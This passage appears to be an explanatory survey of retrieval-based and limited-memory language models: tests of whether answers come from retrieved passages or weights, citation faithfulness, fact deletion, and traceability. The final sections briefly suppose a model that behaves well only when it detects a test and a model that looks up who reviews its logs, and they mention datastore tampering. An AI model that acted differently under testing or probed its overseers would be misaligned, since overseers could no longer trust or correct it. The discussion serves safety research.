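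We can't always tell from a record of questions, passages and answers whether a model read its answers in the passages or recalled them from its weights, because the record would be identical if the answers were the same. The reasoning is the same as in Santos-Grueiro's theorem.

Yu and colleagues chose questions for which they already knew the model's own answer, then gave the model a passage that supported a different answer, such as Rome instead of Paris. The results below are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, on 113 questions.

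| Passage in the prompt | Model keeps its own answer | Model gives the new answer | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the model's own answer | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Supports the new answer | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| The same, in different words | 35% | 65% | 1% |
| The same, with its words shuffled | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| Unrelated | 88% | 7% | 4% |
| Supports both answers | 65% | 7% | 28% |

Shuffling the passage's words halved its influence, while paraphrasing it made almost no difference. The model was therefore responding to the passage's meaning and not just to the presence of certain words. On another set of questions, the same model followed the passage 94 per cent of the time, so a figure from one kind of question does not apply to another.

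*Cited but Unused* (2026) uses this idea to test citations. A citation is *correct* if the cited passage supports the claim, and *faithful* if the passage also influenced what the model wrote. Suppose an answer gives the height of a tower as 120 metres and cites a passage with the same figure. The tester changes 120 to 150 wherever it appears in the passages and their titles, and runs the model again. The tester attributes an answer of 150 to the passages and an answer of 120 to the model's weights, and discards any other result.

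This test requires control over what the model reads, but not access to its weights or activations. However, it shows how the model uses the altered passage, which may differ from how it used the original. A model might take "Paris" from the original passage but not "Rome" from the altered one, because "Rome" conflicts with everything else it has learned. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the original answer came from the weights. Yu and colleagues accept that their own experiments have the same limitation.

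Khan and Bhuyan found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Models often wrote the answer first and then attached a passage that looked close enough. None of the three search agents trained with reinforcement learning cited sources more faithfully than the model they were built from, and one did slightly worse. That makes sense because their training rewarded correct answers, and an answer can be correct whatever its source.

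Yu and colleagues compared a model's internal activations when a passage agreed with the model's own answer and when it conflicted with it. The size of the difference predicted well which source Llama would follow. Given one question where Llama followed the passage and one where it did not, this measure distinguished them 96 per cent of the time. The position of the difference along one particular direction distinguished them only 59 per cent of the time. Yet moving the activations along that direction switched 24 of 110 answers from the model's own to the passage's, with little effect on other behaviour, while an equally large change based on size alone switched none. A signal that predicts what a model will do is not always the one to change to control it.

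A list of retrieved passages shows what the model could read. If none of the passages contains or implies a fact in the answer, the model must have got it from somewhere else, most likely its weights. If a passage contains the fact, the list alone can't show that the model used it, though repeated tests with edited passages can give much stronger evidence that it did. In terms of description length, the passages make part of the table readable but leave the program in the weights. The list also doesn't explain why the search returned these passages and not others. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the search used lists of numbers produced by a network with 8 billion weights, which was larger than any of the models that read the results.

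## Training experiments that keep facts out of the weights

Some researchers try to remove doubt about whether an answer came from the datastore or the weights. They train the model not to store facts in its weights, so it has to look them up.

The simplest way to keep facts out of a model's weights is to leave whole sources out of its training text. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) did this for legal reasons, training a model with 1.3 billion weights only on text that is out of copyright or has a permissive licence, such as court decisions and open-source code. They put news, recent books, emails and medical notes in datastores that the model used when making predictions, not during training. If the owner of a text withdraws it from the datastore, it no longer affects the model's predictions.

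On eight kinds of text that were mostly missing from its training data, SILO had an average perplexity of 19.0 without a datastore. Adding a datastore of the same kind of text, searched as in kNN-LM, lowered this to 12.0. An ordinary model of similar size, trained mostly on legally riskier text, scored 11.3, so the datastore closed about 90 per cent of the gap. Min and colleagues swapped parts of the two models and found that most of the remaining gap came from the weights, not the search. SILO's weights also store facts from its permitted training text in the usual way, so they are no more readable than any other model's.

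### Marking facts in the training text

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, separate the facts from the rest of each sentence. Their design is now usually called a *limited-memory model*. Their example is a sentence about Napoleon's birth. Knowing that people are born on a certain date and in a certain place is useful to a model in many other sentences, but Napoleon's own birth date is useful in very few, and the model can't infer it from anything else.

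They write each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, Birth Date and August 15, 1769. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small sample of documents. A smaller model learned from this sample and marked the rest of a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens, which produced a datastore of 54.6 million facts. The training text then contains a lookup before each fact:

Napoleon was born on [look up: Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

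The model trains on this text by predicting the next token, as usual, but the measure of error skips the values that come from the datastore:

L = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens), summed over all tokens except the looked-up values

Each part of the sentence therefore teaches the model something different.

| Part of the text | Counts towards the error? | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes | Ordinary language |
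| The start of the lookup, "Napoleon" and "Birth Date" | Yes | When to look something up, and what to ask for |
| The date inside the lookup | No | Nothing directly |
| The date in the original sentence | Yes | To copy the value it has just received |

In the last row, the model still trains on the date, but it can predict the date by copying it from the text just before. As in retrieval-trained models, this leaves little pressure to memorise it.

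When the finished model writes about Napoleon, a lookup works as follows.

1. The model writes a marker that opens a lookup, then "Napoleon" and "Birth Date".
2. A small separate network turns this query into a list of numbers and finds the stored entry with the most similar list.
3. If the similarity is at least 0.6 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a program inserts the stored value into the text. Otherwise it inserts "unknown".
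4. The model continues from there, normally by repeating the value.

### Accuracy with and without the datastore

Zhao and colleagues trained four such models, with 124 to 382 million weights, and an ordinary version of each on the same text. Looking facts up reduced perplexity by about 2 points on average, even when the models had to write their own queries. But Zhao and colleagues told the models where to make each lookup, so this test didn't measure whether the models could decide that themselves.

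The researchers also had the models write short biographies and complete factual statements. The biography score is roughly the percentage of claims that a trusted source supports.

| Model | Biographies | Statements completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382 million weights | 14.0 | 52.0% |
| Limited-memory, 382 million weights | 31.9 | 58.1% |
| The same model with its datastore switched off | 12.8 | 38.5% |
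| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 34.0 | 60.5% |

The limited-memory model came close to Llama 2, a model 18 times its size, on both tests. However, the smaller model learned only from Wikipedia, which suits these tests, while Llama 2 learned from general web text. About two thirds of the smaller model's claims in the biographies still had no support.

The lookups make some mistakes easy to find. In a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the model looked up the year he joined a club, and the datastore returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale. The model then wrote "2013", and anyone reading the record can see that the year didn't come from that lookup.

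With the datastore off, the model still completed 38.5 per cent of the statements. Some of these answers must be guesses from context, since "is an Indian" often comes before "actor", but Zhao and colleagues accept that some factual knowledge remains in the weights. The drop in accuracy isn't a reliable measure of how much remains, since a model that has always had lookups may do badly without them partly because it isn't used to working that way.

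They also tested this more directly in a separate experiment with facts about fictional authors, measuring how well a model could predict each value before receiving it. The predictions soon became accurate under ordinary training, but stayed poor throughout when training skipped the values.

### Deleting a fact

If a fact is only in the datastore, deleting its entry should make the model forget it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They used an existing Llama model with a billion weights, rather than one of the models they had trained from scratch, and first taught it to use lookups. They then put the facts about the authors into the datastore and deleted those about ten authors, 5 per cent of the data.

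The deletion succeeds if the edited model answers like one that never trained on the deleted authors. A statistical test could not distinguish the two models' answers, and the edited model still did as well on everything else. The best competing method, which changes the weights by further training, damaged the model's knowledge of the authors it was supposed to keep.

Invented authors are a favourable case because the original Llama model could not have known anything about them, and GPT-4o had marked the facts in the whole dataset. A real person's birthplace may appear in thousands of documents, in many wordings. If the marking misses some of them, the model trains on those in the ordinary way. Someone who deletes the entry could then believe the fact is gone when part of it is still in the weights. The model may also be able to infer a deleted fact from the remaining entries.

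### Queries that nobody can read

*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) changed how the model looks up a fact. The model writes a single marker, and the program uses the model's activations at that point as the query. The datastore pairs lists of numbers like these with short pieces of text, which no longer have to fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. During training, another model writes a question for each marked fact, such as "When was Napoleon born?". A second term in the measure of error moves the activations at the fact closer to those for its own question and further from those for other questions.

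The results below are for models with 360 million weights, all trained on Wikipedia. The middle column shows results for an improved version of the earlier design, which writes its queries as text.

| Test | Ordinary model | Text queries | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, datastore off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA (little-known subjects) | 16.2 | 26.6 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
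| SimpleQA Verified (hard factual questions) | 0.3 | 5.6 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| Completing statements | 46.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Biographies | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Perplexity on held-out articles also fell, from 14.0 for the ordinary model to 10.5. A version trained on 90 billion tokens of web text scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the public leaderboard. That benchmark is meant to measure recall of facts stored in a model's weights, so the comparison is little evidence of the two models' general ability.

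An ordinary model with search added is harder to beat. With four Wikipedia passages in the prompt, the ordinary counterpart of the web-trained model scored 42.5 on TriviaQA, compared with 36.9 for Co-LMLM, and completed 86.4 per cent of the statements, compared with 54.5 per cent for Co-LMLM. Co-LMLM did better on PopQA and SimpleQA Verified. Combining the two methods gave better results than Co-LMLM alone on all four tests.

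The new queries make the model less transparent, because Co-LMLM's output shows only what came back from a lookup, and not what was looked up, such as Napoleon's birth date, as the older model's output does. Feldman and colleagues also trained a version that writes out a full question before each lookup. It was much less accurate, scoring 7.5 on SimpleQA Verified compared with Co-LMLM's 21.7, and it took about 13 times as long to form each query.

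Most mistakes came from the search. Of 45 errors in a sample of PopQA questions, 32 occurred because the datastore returned the wrong result, 12 because the model didn't request the answer, and one because the model received the right answer but didn't use it. Forcing a lookup before every PopQA answer corrected 101 answers and made 63 correct ones wrong. The model's decision to look something up therefore affects its answers, and nobody has explained the weights that produce that decision.

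### Learning to use a search engine

In the largest experiment of this kind, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (*Search From the Start*, 2026) trained models with up to 3.3 billion weights to write ordinary web searches. They added search queries and results to more than 60 billion tokens of web documents. As in the limited-memory models, the search results don't count toward the training error. On factual questions, their 1.4-billion-weight model with search matched or beat an ordinary model with 3.3 billion weights.

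A smaller experiment, using models with 360 million weights and Wikipedia text, shows when facts stay out of the weights. The researchers varied what the models received in place of search results during training, then measured the models' perplexity.

| Search results during training | Without search | With results like those in training | With the model's own searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 7.57 | 10.01 | 9.70 |
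| Real results | 7.96 | 7.44 | 7.78 |
| Summaries that contain the answer | 10.17 | 5.03 | 10.07 |

A model trained with real search results did almost as well without search as the ordinary model. Its weights must therefore have stored nearly as much, even though the training loss excluded the search results. Real results often lack the fact that comes next in the document, so training still rewarded memorising it. When the results always contained the answer, the model stored much less but did badly with real searches. Developers who want to keep facts out of the weights need a datastore that nearly always supplies those facts, both in training and in use.

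Models trained this way also follow retrieved text more closely than ordinary models do, even when the text is false. In one test, Ponkshe and colleagues supplied a passage giving Einstein's year of birth as 1889 instead of 1879. Following the text closely makes these models easier to correct, but it also lets anyone who can tamper with the datastore change their answers.

The advantage may shrink as models grow. When a stronger model wrote the search queries for all the models, the search-trained models answered more questions correctly than ordinary ones at 400 million and 1.4 billion weights, but fewer at 3.3 billion. The researchers suggest that larger ordinary models already store more facts and make better use of information in the prompt.

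### Tracing an output to training examples

In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to making a model's knowledge traceable. Their models build each prediction from *prototypes*, which are patterns of activations that training keeps close to groups of similar passages in the training text. The models don't fetch anything when they run.

An ordinary model turns its final activations, z, into a score for every possible next token by multiplying them by a matrix, W. A prototype model first finds the few prototypes most similar to z, up to 32 of 16,384 in the largest model. It then divides the scores into parts:

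scores = W r + a₁(W p₁) + a₂(W p₂) + …

Here each p is a prototype, each a is its similarity to z, and r is whatever the prototypes leave out. When a small model trained on children's stories is given the unfinished sentence "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little", one prototype raises the score of "bit", another raises the scores of "help" and "work", and a third raises those of "love", "care" and "effort". A reader can look up the training passages nearest to each prototype.

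Ley and colleagues trained models with up to 1.6 billion weights on up to 50 billion tokens. Trained on one collection of web text, the largest prototype model averaged 48.9 per cent on seven standard tests, the same as an ordinary model. Trained on another, it averaged 47.3 per cent against the ordinary model's 49.7, and needed five times as much training text to catch up. The prototypes added less than 2 per cent to the number of weights and slowed training by about 3 per cent.

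People can also weaken a prototype without retraining the model. When the team suppressed 86 prototypes associated with sexual content, the average amount of such content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, with no measurable loss of quality. However, whatever the model learned from those passages is still in its weights.

The tracing has two further limits. First, a passage near a prototype resembles the current context, but the model might have given the same answer had it never trained on that passage. Testing this would require retraining the model without the passage, which the team leaves to future work. Second, the design changes only the last step of the computation, so a reader can see which prototypes supported a word but not how the earlier layers produced the activations that selected them. Ley and colleagues propose putting prototypes in those layers too. Weight-sparse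 transformers, by contrast, simplify the connections throughout the network.

### How much of a model stores facts?

If facts take up most of a model's weights, moving them out could leave a much smaller model to explain. *KARLA* (2026), another design for connecting a model to a store of facts, cites an estimate that language models can hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. Suppose each of the 54.6 million facts marked in Wikipedia needs 10 bits, slightly more than a birthday needs. The facts would then take 546 million bits, or 273 million weights, which is about 70 per cent of the largest model that Zhao and colleagues trained. The 10 bits are a guess, and many values need fewer bits because they are easier to predict than a birthday, but facts could still fill much of a small model.

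These experiments don't establish what share of a large model's weights stores facts, and the share may change with size. A model with 5 per cent as many weights as Llama 2 did nearly as well on the biographies, but they test little except facts, so the result doesn't show that about 95 per cent of Llama 2's weights store facts. On five tests of language and common sense, the web-trained Co-LMLM averaged 55.1 per cent, almost the same as its ordinary twin. An ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights and far more training data scored 69.9. Moving facts out of the small model did not give it the larger model's other abilities.

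The tests of language and common sense also could not have revealed much damage to the smallest models' reasoning, because these models scored close to chance. The limited-memory model with 382 million weights averaged 37.8 per cent and its twin 37.7, where guessing would give 30.7.

### Costs and scale

Someone has to mark the facts before training begins, and the marking is imperfect. In a check of 790 annotations for Co-LMLM, 76 per cent were fully correct. The marking missed only 19 of 723 facts, but each miss leaves a fact for the model to memorise. Some of the questions also revealed facts that the model was supposed to look up.

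Training and running the models also take extra computation. Search queries and results made up more than a third of the tokens processed by the largest model that Ponkshe and colleagues trained. Co-LMLM's larger datastore has 2.2 billion entries, and the researchers had to compress the lists of numbers to fit them into memory. Because those lists come from the model's activations, further training can make them out of date. Feldman and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem, and it matters because companies train chatbots further after they have learned to predict text.

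These models are all far smaller than the best ones. Kimi K3 has about 850 times as many weights as the largest search-trained model and more than 7,000 times as many as the largest limited-memory model trained from scratch.

### What stays in the weights

A limited-memory model still keeps its grammar, general knowledge and methods of reasoning in its weights. The weights also determine when it looks something up, what query it sends and how it uses the result. Zhao and colleagues' method covers only facts that can be written as an entity, a relation and a value. Co-LMLM covers a wider range, but only short pieces of text, which excludes arguments and long procedures.

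Any aims the model has would also stay in the weights. For example, a model might behave well only when it detects a test. That rule is not a fact that an annotator would mark in a Wikipedia article. The model would have picked it up gradually, perhaps in the later training that turns it into an assistant, and deleting entries from the datastore would not remove it. Tracing words to prototypes might not reveal it either, because the earlier layers could apply the rule before any prototype becomes active. These designs therefore make the least controversial part of a model readable, but they don't make the part that worries Amodei any easier to read.

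These methods could still make a dangerous model less capable. A developer could leave the properties of nerve agents out of the datastore, and a model that had never stored them would have to find them elsewhere. This protection would be weak if the model could also search the web. Lookups also leave a record. If a model that was supposed to tidy a spreadsheet looked up who reviews its logs, a person or a program could notice. This monitoring works best when the queries are text, but Co-LMLM gave up text queries for accuracy.

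A smaller set of weights that stores fewer facts might also be easier to interpret. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining their models with mechanistic interpretability, but none of these experiments tested whether the remaining weights are easier to explain. Researchers could test this by planting the same hidden behaviour in a limited-memory model and an ordinary counterpart, then checking whether investigators find it more often in the limited-memory model.
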